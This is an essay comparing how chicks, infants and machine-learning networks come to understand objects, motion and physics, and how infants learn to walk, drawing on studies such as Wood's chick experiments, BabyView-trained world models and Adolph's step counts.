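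In 2011, Chiandetti and Vallortigara tested whether chicks expect objects to be solid. The chicks had learned to rejoin their imprinting object after it disappeared behind one of two identical screens. In the test, the object disappeared and the chicks faced two different screens, only one of which could be hiding it. The other was too short or too narrow, or sloped in a way that left no room for a solid object underneath. The chicks chose the screen that could have hidden the object, even if they had never been able to touch or peck it. *The development of support intuitions and object causality in juvenile Eurasian jays* lists this result among the evidence for core knowledge. However, according to the review *Thinking chickens*, chicks had more trouble predicting where a ball would end up from the direction it was moving before it disappeared.

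However, chicks in ordinary cages can see things pass in and out of view. In *Young domestic chicks spontaneously represent the absence of objects*, for example, each chick could put its head through a round hole in its cage and look out. Wood, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues (2024) removed this experience in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*. For four days, eight chicks saw one object moving around an otherwise empty virtual room, where it never passed behind anything. In the tests that followed, two screens rose from the floor when the chick approached its object, and the object went behind one of them and stayed there for two minutes.

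All eight chicks spent more of the first minute beside the correct screen. In a harder version, one screen slid across to cover the object, then slid back with the object still behind it. Seven of the eight chicks went to the right place. When testing started, the chicks had been awake for a total of about 48 hours, compared with roughly 1,065 hours for the youngest babies who passed the rotating-screen test.

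Testing lasted six days, with over 700 trials per chick, so the averages include many trials after the chicks had started to see objects disappear. A second experiment makes it unlikely that they learned the rule during testing. Four chicks were raised watching an object go behind a screen and come out from behind the same screen. Four others always saw it come out from behind the opposite screen, as if it had teleported. Both patterns were perfectly predictable, and the chicks saw thousands of examples. In the tests, all eight went to the screen where the object had disappeared, including the four that had never seen it come back from there. Each group had only four chicks, but the result was statistically clear for each bird individually.

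Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence develops before hatching. They suggest that waves of spontaneous activity in the retina, which travel as connected patches, give the unhatched brain practice with something like objects, and that a critical period then fixes the result. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2024), in *Woods' new preprint on object permanence*, offers a different explanation, which he calls a hunch. The superior colliculus, an evolutionarily old brain structure that Spelke also invokes for newborns and the moving rod, might keep a map of where important things are and shift it along with any visible motion. A chick with such a map would go to the correct screen without any learning before or after hatching.

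If Byrnes is right, the chick's head start is narrower than it looks. The chick has a good way of finding its mother, but that might not help it predict what happens when somebody lets go of a box.

Experience also matters more than the main result suggests. Wood and colleagues note that chicks develop impaired object permanence if they grow up with objects that visibly jump from place to place. Either chicks need to see smooth motion to develop object permanence, or seeing jumps damages an ability they already had.

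### Networks raised on the same views

A week in the chamber might be enough for the chicks to learn to recognize objects, so their quick success with new angles doesn't show that they were born with the ability. To find out, Pandey, Wood and Wood built a copy of the chamber in a video-game engine and recorded 80,000 small images from a camera moving around inside it (*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, 2023). They trained vision transformers on these images. These networks cut an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to each other, without assuming that neighboring patches belong together.

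The training used no labels. Each image t gets an internal code, and training lowers this quantity:

loss = −log [ (S(t, t+1) + S(t, t+2)) / Σ S(t, k) ]

S(a, b) is e raised to the similarity of codes a and b divided by 0.5, and the sum runs over all the other images k in the batch. The loss falls when an image's code is more similar to the codes of the next two frames, a window of about 300 milliseconds, than to those of the other images in the batch. Images that appear close together in time therefore end up with similar codes.

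Pandey and colleagues then froze each network and trained a simple classifier on top of it to tell the two objects apart. The classifier was trained on labeled images from 11 of the 12 ranges of angles and tested on the twelfth. Most of the networks did as well as the chicks or better, and they still matched the chicks when the classifier was trained on only one range. The chicks never got labels, however. In a version of the test without labels, the networks beat chance, which is a weaker result than matching the chicks.

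The networks' 80,000 training images would last a little over two hours at ten frames a second. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a chick receives about three million images in its first week, assuming that a brain takes in about ten a second. By that count, the networks needed less data than the chicks got. But the training program went through the images 100 times, for a total of eight million presentations. A network can learn from little data if it is trained on the same data repeatedly, whereas a living animal sees things only as they happen.

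The 2024 experiments measured how much of the ability came from the networks' design. They mostly used convolutional networks, which have some assumptions about space built in. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on new angles, where guessing would give 50%.

| Convolutional network | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, trained on successive frames | 52.5 | 77.2 |
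| 10 layers, trained on altered copies of single images | 60.1 | 88.9 |
| 34 layers, trained on altered copies of single images | 76.1 | 80.3 |

The largest network was right three times out of four before training and improved little with it. The smallest started near chance and after training did almost as well as the largest. Built-in structure and learning could largely substitute for each other, at least on this task. Wood, a coauthor, gave up his 2013 conclusion that the newborn brain has innate machinery for recognizing objects from any angle. He now thinks it has an innate general mechanism for learning from sequences of views.

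In the International Congress of Infant Studies' *Solving the origins of knowledge*, Wood goes further and describes such networks as blank slates without innate knowledge. This seems too strong, because the training rule treats whatever appears within 300 milliseconds as probably the same thing, somewhat like Spelke's principle of continuity. The researchers also programmed the camera to keep the object in view as it moved and to turn in every direction at each stop, which a chick has to do on its own.

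Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, trained transformers on views of a single object and found that they learned to group new objects by shape instead of color. Most of the networks failed to do this when the researchers shuffled the frames, and they did little better when the camera jumped between places or no longer turned. With video from adults' head cameras, the transformers learned about shape only if the researchers altered or removed the colors in some images or applied a filter that imitated the retina, which has color vision mainly at its center. Convolutional networks could learn from less varied views, so their built-in assumptions about space reduced the data they needed. Those assumptions may also make them less like chicks. In *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains*, transformers, like chicks, failed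 to learn to recognize objects from line drawings, while convolutional networks succeeded.

Networks did much worse when they had to act. Pak and colleagues put 312 of them in simulated bodies in the virtual chamber and rewarded them for finding new things to look at. All the real chicks imprinted, but only 37 percent of the simulated ones did, and 5 percent recognized the object from new angles. Another 21 percent preferred the unfamiliar object, presumably because it looked more like the view they had already seen.

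Garimella and colleagues made the task easier by rewarding their agents for keeping the object large in view. Nearly all of these agents imprinted, but none recognized the object on a new background. Neither ten times as much training nor vision networks pretrained on huge image collections helped. Parts of those networks did separate the object from its background, but the agents didn't use this information. Garimella and colleagues tried only a limited range of algorithms, so a better one may well pass. Still, the result is a bad sign for robots, because separating the object from its background was easier than learning to use that information. None of these experiments gave the networks the hidden-object tests, which provide the strongest evidence for something inborn in chicks.

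### What fits in a genome

*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) argues that most animal behavior comes from the genome and not from clever learning. On Zador's account, animals learn so fast because they are born with highly structured brains. But the genome is too small to describe that structure in full.

The human genome is about 3 billion base pairs long. Each pair is one of four letters, which takes two bits, so the genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion connections. Identifying the neuron a connection leads to takes log₂(86 billion), or about 36 bits. A full list would therefore take about 450 terabytes, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even without recording the strength of each connection. The roundworm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons and around 7,000 connections, would need less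 than 10 kilobytes, which its genome could easily store.

People must therefore inherit compact rules for growing a brain, such as which types of cell connect to which. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. The bottleneck prevents people from inheriting detail, but they could still inherit expectations, because a short rule can have large effects. The chicken's genome is only about a third as long as ours, yet chicks walk on their first day. *Rethinking Innateness* argues that babies could be born knowing physics only if biology fixed the detailed connections of the cortex. If so, the bottleneck means that a short set of rules would have to produce useful detailed connections.

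In artificial networks, a compact code can specify abilities that need no training. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) used a small network as a stand-in for the genome. Given the labels of two neurons in a larger network, the small network outputs the strength of the connection between them. It can be thousands of times more compact than the list of connections it replaces, yet the large network it generates can perform nearly as well without training as a fully trained one. On harder problems, networks compressed this way also adapted better to new tasks. *Complex computation from developmental priors* describes a related method, which improves a network by adjusting its wiring rules instead of its individual connections. Neither result shows that a real genome encodes anything about solid objects, but both make it harder to argue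 that it couldn't.

### Whether evolution counts as pretraining

Evolution gives a newborn animal a prior, as pretraining on half a million hours of recordings did for GEN-1. But the two processes are less alike than calling evolution "pretraining" suggests.

Every copy of a pretrained network starts with all the connection strengths learned in pretraining. Three billion of them at 16 bits each take up six gigabytes, eight times the most a human genome could hold. An animal instead inherits instructions for growth and has to build its brain from them.

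The two processes also get very different feedback. Gradient descent gets an error to correct from every recorded action. Natural selection registers only how many offspring an animal leaves, and whatever the animal learned in its lifetime dies with it. Adding up the waking hours of a baby's ancestors would therefore produce a huge number with no clear meaning. (Forecasters who estimate how much computation evolution used run into a similar problem.)

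Evolution also shaped the eyes, the limbs, the urge to follow a mother and the learning rule. The closest equivalent in robotics is the decades engineers have spent trying out cameras, grippers, network designs and training methods. Wood's laboratory did a little of this when it chose a learning rule based on time and added an artificial retina.

### Foals, chicks and helpless babies

Trinity College Dublin's *Babies use 'helpless' infant period to learn powerful foundation models* (2024) points out that horses and chickens can walk on the day they are born. Evidently, a genome can hold enough information for an animal to walk with almost no practice. Human babies take about a year to walk. The usual explanation is that limits on the mother's body force birth while the baby's brain is still very immature.

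Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024), in *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, reject this. Comparisons of brain development milestones across species show that human newborns' brains aren't especially immature compared with those of animals that are helpless for less time. They propose that babies spend the helpless months on something like pretraining, learning general representations that they can later adapt to many tasks. Babies would then start slowly because they are becoming generalists, whereas chicks would be specialists that are ready at once.

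The brain comparisons mainly count against the old explanation and don't show what the helpless months are for. Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu (2025), in *'Helpless' infants are active, goal-directed agents*, accept that babies' brains are relatively mature at birth but object to the picture of a baby passively absorbing data. The analogy also doesn't explain the difference in data. Cusack himself says in Medical Xpress (2024) that foundation models need vastly more data than babies do.

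Chickens and humans last had a common ancestor about 300 million years ago, but Wood's group points out that their brains still have a similar overall layout and process vision with similar circuits. The chicks therefore show that a brain of this general kind can keep track of things that disappear without first having watched things disappear. Babies may still develop this ability differently. A chick that loses its mother on the first day may die, whereas a baby's parents carry it around, so an inborn ability to keep track of things would matter more to a chick's survival. The simulated chambers show that a few hours of views can be enough to learn to recognize an object, but not that chicks or babies learn it that way. To find out what a child's own experience could teach, researchers have to record what children see.

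## Models trained on video from children's head cameras

If ordinary experience can teach infants what they know about objects, a network trained on a recording of that experience should be able to learn it too. Success would show that what a child sees contains enough information for some general learner, but not that babies learn the same way. Failure is harder to interpret, because the network could lack innate knowledge, a better learning rule, or just the many hours of experience that the camera didn't record.

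Much of the early work used the SAYCam video collection. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) reports that three children each wore a head camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months, producing 472 hours of video, or 0.13 years of an infant's waking time. Emin Orhan and colleagues found that a generic network could learn useful representations of objects from this video without labels. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from one child's recordings, and it learned to match some words to the right objects.

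Researchers usually had to train an extra layer on labeled examples to get answers from such networks. In *Learning visual cognition from children's visual experiences*, Aw, Lee and colleagues (2025) object that this weakens any claim about development, since animals make sense of what they see without labels. The same Stanford group then built a system that doesn't need them.

### Filling in a mostly hidden frame

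In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained the Zero-shot World Model on BabyView, a newer collection of 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 children. Most of the video comes from children between about five months and three years old at home, and about 100 hours come from a preschool.

The training program picks two frames between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart and cuts each into 1,024 small squares, or patches. The network, written Ψ, receives the whole first frame, f₁, but only a random 10 percent of the patches from the second, f₂. It has to fill in the other 90 percent. Training lowers the squared difference between the predicted frame f̂₂ and the real one:

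loss = average of ‖f₂ − f̂₂‖² over the hidden patches

The hundred or so visible patches of f₂ can't show what everything in the room looks like, so the network has to take colors and textures from f₁. But f₁ doesn't show how anything is about to move, so the network can get that only from the visible patches. It therefore learns to handle appearance and motion separately, with a few patches carrying most of the information about motion. In a check on 100 internet clips, Aw and colleagues measured the error only on patches they never revealed. Revealing ten patches cut this error by 65 percent, and revealing a tenth of the patches cut it by 90 percent.

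The full training run used about 102 million pairs of frames. If each pair counts as one frame, that is about 950 hours of video, or roughly one pass through BabyView.

### Perturb, compare and aggregate

A network trained this way only completes pictures. To get motion, depth or objects out of it, Aw and colleagues change its input slightly and look at what changes in its output:

x′ = perturb(x)

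difference = compare(Ψ(x), Ψ(x′))

answer = aggregate(difference)

To find where a point on a rolling ball went between the two frames, the program paints a small white dot on that point in f₁ and runs the network twice, with and without the dot. It then subtracts one predicted second frame from the other. The difference is largest where the network has moved the dot, and the distance from the starting point gives the motion. The program estimates depth the same way, using left and right camera images instead of earlier and later frames. Nearer points shift further between the two views.

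To find an object such as a mug, the program simulates a push. It copies one patch of the mug to a spot about 30 pixels away in the second frame, and the network fills in the rest. If the network has learned that mugs move in one piece, it draws the whole mug in the new place and leaves the table unchanged. The dot method then measures which pixels moved, and a threshold turns them into an outline. The program repeats this in eight directions and combines the outlines. It also keeps the corners of the picture unchanged, because otherwise the network could reproduce the push as camera movement.

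In the physics test, the network gets a picture of a hand and one or two objects on a table, plus a patch showing where the hand ends up, and has to predict the rest of the final picture. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than to the starting picture.

All these tests are zero-shot in the sense that the tasks and the test images were new to the network. Its training included no labeled examples of motion, depth or object outlines.

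### What it learned from 868 hours, and from 132

The table shows Aw and colleagues' results for their smaller network, which has 170 million parameters, and for some competing models. The motion score is the average percentage of points located to within a few pixels. The depth score is the percentage of pairs of points in which the network correctly picked the farther one (guessing gives 50). The object score is the overlap between predicted and true outlines, from 0 to 1.

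| Network and training | Motion | Depth | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot World Model, BabyView | 61.6 | 94.2 | 0.50 |
| Same, with 90% of both frames hidden | 54.2 | 71.8 | 0.48 |
| Same, with 45% of both frames hidden | 48.2 | 73.8 | 0.21 |
| Zero-shot World Model, about 7,000 hours of varied video | 71.3 | 98.1 | 0.52 |
| V-JEPA 2, BabyView | 21.5 | 68.0 | 0.37 |
| V-JEPA 2, large-scale internet video | 29.3 | 46.6 | 0.25 |
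| Best specialized network trained with labels | 62.5 | 100 | 0.62 |

On motion, the network trained on children's video scored within a point of the best specialized network given the same two frames. Training on eight times as much video, from far more varied sources, raised the motion score by about ten points but hardly helped with objects.

On the physics test, the smaller network was right 94 percent of the time and a larger one 95 percent. The test uses 100 pairs of pictures to check whether a network predicts that objects hold together, support one another, push one another on contact and stay put when nothing touches them. It is fairly lenient, since a network passes if it moves the right object in roughly the right way. A stricter score measures how much of the actual change from the starting picture the network predicted. The larger network averaged 0.85 out of 1 on this score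 and did worst on objects supporting other objects.

Aw and colleagues then trained the system on 132 hours of video from a single child, recorded between the ages of 9 and 30 months. It did about as well on most tasks. It also did about as well when it was shown each clip only once, in order of the child's age, with some shuffling within each day or a shorter period. This is a harder and more realistic test because networks often forget earlier material when data arrive in order.

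The recordings total 132 hours, or about 13 days of waking time, but they are spread over 21 months and sample about 2 percent of the time the child was awake. They therefore give a learner more variety than two ordinary weeks would.

The network made 80 percent of its eventual improvement on depth after the equivalent of about four days of waking experience. Reaching the same point took eight days for physics, 17 for motion and 66 for object outlines. Infants may not follow this order, since four-month-olds already group the ends of a moving rod into one object. Aw and colleagues warn that the order partly reflects how hard each test is.

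### What made the difference

The second and third rows of the table come from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see how much it mattered. This one removed the lopsided masking. The standard version leaves all of one frame and 10 percent of the other visible during training, while the ablation hid 45 percent of both frames, leaving 55 percent of each visible. Both add up to 110 percent of a frame, so the two networks had the same video and the same number of visible patches, but spreading the patches evenly lowered the depth score by 20 points and more than halved the score for objects.

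The special readouts also helped, but less. Aw and colleagues tested the standard network with a simpler method, which looks for the patch in the second frame whose internal code is most similar to that of the patch in the first. This method scored 52.6 for motion, 87.2 for depth and, in a version adapted to outlines, 0.42 for objects. The evenly masked networks did much worse with this method too, so the lopsided task improved what the network learned, not only how well the readouts worked.

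V-JEPA 2, a network from Meta, also learns by filling in hidden parts of video, but it predicts internal codes for the missing parts instead of pixels. After Meta's usual training on internet video, it scored 96 percent on the physics test. After training on BabyView, it scored 37 percent, which means its predictions were usually closer to the starting picture than to what happened. Training on BabyView also reduced V-JEPA 2's ability to predict recorded brain activity in higher visual areas by about 10 percent, compared with about 2 percent for the Zero-shot World Model.

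This result suggests that the learning task determines whether a child's video is enough, but the evidence may be weaker than it looks. Aw and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 with its default settings, and settings tuned for 868 hours of video might have worked better. They also had to score it on its internal codes because it doesn't produce pictures. V-JEPA 2 also did better on depth and objects after training on BabyView than after training on internet video, so the child's video wasn't worse for everything.

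### Hidden objects, and what the test leaves out

The physics test contains no hidden objects, so it doesn't test object permanence, the subject of the best-known infant experiments. The network compares two frames less than half a second apart and keeps no record of a toy that went behind a screen several seconds earlier. Aw and colleagues considered including hidden-object tasks but decided that they mainly measure working memory, so a failure would say little about physical reasoning. That choice is sensible for this network, but it excludes the ability for which nativists have their strongest evidence, including experiments in which chicks followed a hidden object without ever having seen one disappear.

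The network also makes only one prediction for each scene, so it blurs the possible outcomes together when there are several. This makes it unsuitable for longer predictions. It is still unclear whether the network has learned that heavy things are harder to push, because the only test so far was informal and used 12 scenes.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested the first V-JEPA network with the violation-of-expectation method. They showed it pairs of videos that were identical except that something impossible happened in one, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out. The network predicted what would come next, and they used the size of its error as a measure of surprise. It got a pair right if the error was larger for the impossible video. It got 98 percent of pairs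 right on IntPhys, a benchmark of simple animated scenes, but only 66 and 62 percent on two other benchmarks.

Garrido and colleagues trained a version on only 128 hours of online tutorial videos, and it got over 70 percent right for every property they considered in that comparison. They conclude that understanding intuitive physics does not require hardwired core knowledge. But they kept the amount of training fixed, so the network went through those 128 hours about 2,000 times. That is equivalent to 30 years of continuous video, or about 72 years of an infant's waking hours. The network needed little variety in its video but many repetitions, whereas the Zero-shot World Model went through its video about once.

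V-JEPA was also close to chance on solidity and collisions. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions may be rare in its training video, or that an agent may need to handle objects to learn about them.

### IntPhys 2 and the child's-eye V-JEPA

Several of the same researchers soon produced a harder benchmark, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. Each scene has four videos, arranged so that a movement possible in one setting is impossible in another, which prevents a network from succeeding by preferring one kind of movement. For example, a ball can roll straight along an empty path but not through a brick.

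The V-JEPA model that had scored 98 percent on the old benchmark scored 54 percent on the new one, where guessing gives 50. V-JEPA 2 reached 57.5 percent with the best of about a dozen settings. Adults rating the videos scored 96 percent, but nobody knows how babies would do. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), classifiers trained on the internal representations of various video networks scored between roughly 55 and 68 percent. So the networks contain a limited amount of relevant information that their prediction errors don't show.

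Su and colleagues trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam and tested it on IntPhys 2. It scored 50 percent, the same as guessing. They concluded that learning intuitive physics may require more than video, perhaps also a record of the child's own movements. They also pointed out that SAYCam contains much less than a child sees.

We can learn little about children's video in particular from this result, because the models trained on other video also failed. V-JEPA 2, with about 3,700 times as many hours of training video, scored 52 percent in the same comparison, and the version trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54 percent. The SAYCam network may also have had too little training. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) calculated from the released files that it had processed only about 260 hours of video in total, less than one pass through its 472 hours.

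Even a correct answer on such tests can be misleading. Xu and Cai trained a V-JEPA on BabyView and measured its error only where and when the impossible event became visible. Partway through training, this measure and the error over the whole picture gave different results on 43 of 150 pairs. The SAYCam network got about 80 percent right on continuity by the usual measure, but 54 percent when Xu and Cai counted only the relevant patches, because much of the error that had been taken for surprise came from elsewhere in the scene.

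*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) reports an experiment on V-JEPA 2 in which a ball drops toward either a platform or a gap, then either stops at that height or keeps falling. Stopping is normal on the platform and impossible over the gap. V-JEPA 2 had a larger error for stopping in both cases, so its error was larger when the ball landed on the platform than when it fell through. Psychologists dealt with similar problems in the looking experiments by adding control groups, and a high score from a network needs the same kind of check.

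### PLATO and built-in objects

DeepMind's PLATO, which Luis Piloto and colleagues published in 2022, had much more built in. It received the outline of every object along with the video, turned each object into a separate code and learned to predict how those codes would change. Its design therefore included the assumption that the world consists of objects that last from one frame to the next, but PLATO still had to learn how objects behave from simple computer-generated scenes.

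The model's error was larger for impossible events than for possible ones after as little as 28 hours of video, and comparable networks without separate object codes did worse. This is good evidence that a prior about objects reduces the data needed, but how much is hard to judge, because the scenes were much simpler than a living room and the model was given object outlines, which babies don't get. The Zero-shot World Model instead learns from raw video first and uses a readout to find objects afterward.

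### Learning words from the same video

BabyView has not been enough for learning language, at least with current methods. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of network on BabyView's images and speech and tested whether they could match words and sentences to pictures. The networks scored 50.5 and 53.6 percent, when guessing would score 50. The same designs scored 62 and 67 percent after training on a similar amount of captioned photographs.

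The reason seems to be that people around a child rarely describe what the child is looking at. By Lin and colleagues' measure, the speech in BabyView matches the picture hardly better than shuffled sentences would. The better network still scored 61 percent when they shuffled three quarters of the photo captions, and fell to chance only when they shuffled all of them. Children do learn words from this kind of experience, perhaps by following where people look and point or by remembering what someone just mentioned. The result doesn't contradict the Zero-shot World Model, which learns nothing about names, but it shows that the same 868 hours can be plenty for what that model learns and nearly useless for learning words.

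### A few objects, seen very often

A child's video differs from internet video in content as well as amount. In *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues, 2025), the psychologist Linda Smith and her coauthors examined 87 mealtimes recorded by 14 infants aged 7 to 11 months. For eight common categories, including cups, spoons and chairs, they counted how often each individual object appeared.

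The object a child saw most often in a category, such as one particular cup, made up 48 percent of that category's appearances, and the top three objects made up 78 percent. Carolyn Mervis found the same pattern in an earlier diary study of her one-year-old son, whose experience of ducks consisted mainly of a toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck candy dispenser. Yet infants under a year old will look toward an unfamiliar cup when they hear the word "cup".

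This is puzzling because engineers normally want as many different examples as possible. But a baby sees its one cup upside down, half hidden, on the floor and in the sink, and these views may differ more from one another than views of two different cups would. Ramirez and colleagues call the resulting mixture "lumpy", meaning that it contains clusters of very similar images, with links between the clusters. They suggest that learning how one cup's appearance can change also teaches something about how the appearance of other cups can change.

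To test this, they trained small networks on artificial sets of 1,500 pictures of animal faces or 3,600 pictures of objects. Half of the sets were lumpy, with many views of a few individuals and fewer views of the rest. The others showed all individuals equally often. The networks trained on lumpy sets were slightly better at recognizing new individuals. This held for all three network designs and both kinds of picture.

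The advantage was small, and the networks had correct labels for every picture, so nobody has yet shown that lumpiness helps babies. But repetition, surprisingly, did no harm in these experiments. This fits the results from chicks that needed only one rotating object, and the single-child results, in which a network trained on video of one family's rooms and toys learned almost as much about motion and depth as one trained on video from 34 children. If Smith is right, part of what looks like an innate advantage may come from the order and repetition in a baby's day.

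### Whether the readouts bring innate knowledge back

Aw and colleagues conclude that a small innate scaffold made up of the network's design, its learning rule and the readouts is enough, while everything the network represents about the world is learned. They call this architectural nativism and suggest that evolution may have wired the readouts into the brain as circuits, since such short programs would easily fit in a genome. They think this challenges accounts on which babies are born with a lot of specific content. This position is more cautious than the one in the 2025 abstract, where they referred to "minimal innate priors" although two parts of their system had been pretrained on other data.

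A nativist could reply that the content is in the readouts. The readout for objects amounts to a rule that whatever moves with a pushed part belongs to the same object. This is very close to Spelke's principle of cohesion and to how four-month-olds treat the two ends of the moving rod. The network itself never divides a scene into objects, and the people who wrote the rule for doing so already knew what an object was.

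I would be wrong, though, to credit the rule with all of the work.

The same readout gives an overlap of 0.50 when applied to the standard network, but only 0.21 when applied to the one trained on evenly masked frames. The rule for what counts as an object is built in, which is much less than building in a physics engine, and the network still has to learn from video which parts of a kitchen move together.

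The Zero-shot World Model has no innate grasp of objects by Spelke's standard, which requires a system to work from the first usable input, because it needs the equivalent of 66 days to make most of its progress. If newborns perceive a partly hidden rod as whole when it moves in the right way, they aren't learning about objects as this network does. The results are more damaging to a common argument for nativism, that infants know these things too early to have learned them, because a few hundred hours of video can be enough to learn about motion, depth and simple pushes.

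People also have to operate the readouts. Researchers chose which question to ask of each picture, and for the physics test people marked where the hand was. A baby's brain would have to do this itself, perhaps with help from an inborn tendency to watch hands and moving things. Such tendencies may already have shaped the training video, because the children decided where to point their heads.

The children in BabyView were at least about five months old, and the single child was at least nine months old, but infants pass the rotating-screen test at three and a half months. A closer test would use only video from the first three months of life and include hidden objects. The collection that Ramirez and colleagues used for their mealtime recordings includes infants as young as three weeks, so at least some of the necessary video exists.

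A network can learn a fair amount about how things look and move from video covering between 13 days and three months of a child's waking hours. That is a tiny fraction of the 137 infant waking years of data used to train GEN-1, which suggests that learning how objects move by watching them accounts for little of the difference in data. But none of these networks controls a body, which the children who wore the cameras were also learning to do.

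## Learning to walk

A walker has to control dozens of muscles at once and stay upright on changing ground, which takes much more than predicting the next frame of a video. For about a century, psychologists have studied how infants learn to walk. Robots now learn to walk too, so we can compare the help and practice each gets.

### Newborn steps and why they disappear

A newborn held upright, leaning slightly forward with its feet on a surface, makes stepping movements. *Development of human locomotion* (Lacquaniti, Ivanenko and Zago, 2012) reports that newborns support about 30 to 40 percent of their own weight while stepping. They lift their feet too high, land flat-footed and have no balance. Babies born without most of their brain also step, so the movement must come mainly from the spinal cord and brainstem.

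Babies usually stop stepping at about two months. Researchers used to think that the maturing cortex suppressed stepping as a primitive reflex. Esther Thelen saw a problem with this, because babies lying on their backs keep kicking, and kick more as they get older. In 1982 she and Donna Fisher filmed eight infants aged 5 to 14 days and recorded the activity of four muscle groups in their legs. They concluded that kicks and steps were the same movement, according to *Reflections on motor development research across the 20th century* (Clark, Bardid and colleagues, 2020). If so, it would be odd for the cortex to suppress only one of them. Thelen and Fisher proposed instead that babies' legs become too heavy for their muscles to lift when they are upright.

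*Effects of Support Surface and Optic Flow on Step-Like Movements* (Anderson, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2016) summarizes three experiments that Thelen and colleagues used to test this in 1984. Infants who gained more weight between two and four weeks of age tended to step less at four weeks. Adding weights to four-week-olds' legs reduced their stepping, and holding infants in a tank of water, which made their legs easier to lift, increased it. Later, Thelen and Beverly Ulrich held nine infants over a moving treadmill twice a month from one to seven months of age. The treadmill made them take alternating steps long before they could walk alone.

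More recent experiments suggest that leg weight is only part of the explanation. In 2015, Marianne Barbu-Roth and colleagues found that two-month-olds stepped more when held in the air than when their feet touched a surface. Weight alone can't explain this, because a leg is just as heavy in the air. Anderson and colleagues found the same difference in nine infants averaging 8.5 months who could not yet crawl, but not in nine who could. Most of the non-crawlers pushed both legs stiffly against the floor, which may have prevented them from stepping. *Distinct locomotor precursors in newborn babies* also reports that newborns' muscles work together differently in kicking and stepping, and so disputes that the two are the same movement. Thelen's experiments still show that weight matters, since they changed it directly, and that infants can stop displaying a skill their nervous system retains.

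### Muscle patterns that last into adulthood

In 2011, Nadia Dominici and colleagues examined whether newborn stepping survives in adult walking. They recorded the electrical activity of 24 leg muscles in newborns, toddlers taking their first steps alone, preschoolers and adults. They then looked for a few basic patterns that could reproduce all the recordings:

m_i(t) ≈ w_i1 p_1(t) + w_i2 p_2(t) + …

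Here m_i(t) is the activity of muscle i at moment t of a step. Each p is a pattern of rising and falling activity that all the muscles share, and each weight w determines how strongly one muscle follows that pattern.

Newborns needed only two patterns, one that helps support the body while the foot is on the ground and one that helps swing the leg forward. Toddlers had both of these and two more, which help slow the body as the foot lands and push it forward as the foot leaves the ground. Adults also had four patterns, but with shorter bursts of activity at different times, and preschoolers' patterns were between those of toddlers and adults. According to Medical Xpress' *New insights into how humans learn to walk* (2011), these findings contradicted a common assumption that entirely new patterns replace the primitive ones. Dominici and colleagues also found very similar patterns in rats,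 cats, macaques and guineafowl.

Infants therefore start with a rhythm for their legs but not the ability to walk. Two patterns are compact enough to fit easily through Zador's genomic bottleneck. *Generating variability from motor primitives during infant locomotor development* followed 18 infants from about four days old to about 14 months and found that newborns used their few patterns very inconsistently from one movement to the next. Toddlers had more patterns and used them more regularly. The newborns' inconsistency may be useful because it lets them try many movements with only a few basic commands.

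Some researchers treat newborn stepping as evidence of core knowledge of walking. Adolph, Hoch and Cole (2018), in *Development (of Walking)*, are wary of this because fetuses also move their legs, and in rats and chicks the spinal circuits produce alternating activity even earlier. They argue that any starting point for walking is arbitrary. For a comparison with robots, the fact that infants don't have to discover the stepping rhythm from scratch matters more than whether we call it knowledge.

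### Millions of steps

Karen Adolph, who objected to drawing rich conclusions from infants' looking times, has spent much of her career measuring how they move. In *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012), she and her colleagues found that infants aged 12 to 19 months averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour during free play. Jarrett (2012), in *Why do toddlers bother learning to walk?*, gives the full sample as 151 infants aged 11 to 19 months and says the step count includes crawling. According to the Daily Mail's *Mini marathons*, the researchers filmed more than 130 of them in a laboratory playroom and another 15 at home.

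Infants improve a lot, which the average doesn't show. The figures below for crawlers and new walkers come from *The Costs and Benefits of Development* (Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda, 2014), and the last column is calculated from the others.

| Infants | Steps per hour | Meters per hour | Falls per hour | Steps per fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced crawlers, 12 months | 636 | 100 | 17 | 37 |
| New walkers, 12 months | 1,456 | 297 | 32 | 46 |
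| Average, 12 to 19 months | 2,368 | 701 | 17 | 139 |

New walkers fall nearly twice as often per hour as experienced crawlers, but they also move much more, so they fall no more often over the same distance. This may help explain why infants who crawl well give it up for walking.

At six hours of such play a day, a toddler would take 14,208 steps and fall 102 times. Over six months (180 days), that would come to about 2.6 million steps and 18,000 falls. *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement* uses a lower figure of about 9,000 steps a day, or 1.6 million over the same period. Both totals are rough because they assume that every day is much like the hours researchers sampled. The six months would include 1,080 hours of play, or 0.3 infant waking years, but infants in Adolph's sample were moving for only about a third of the time.

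These totals also leave out the practice before the first step. Infants usually start walking at around 12 months, after a year of kicking and, in most cases, months of crawling or holding on to furniture. *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement* notes that nobody knew how much of this practice an infant needs before it can walk.

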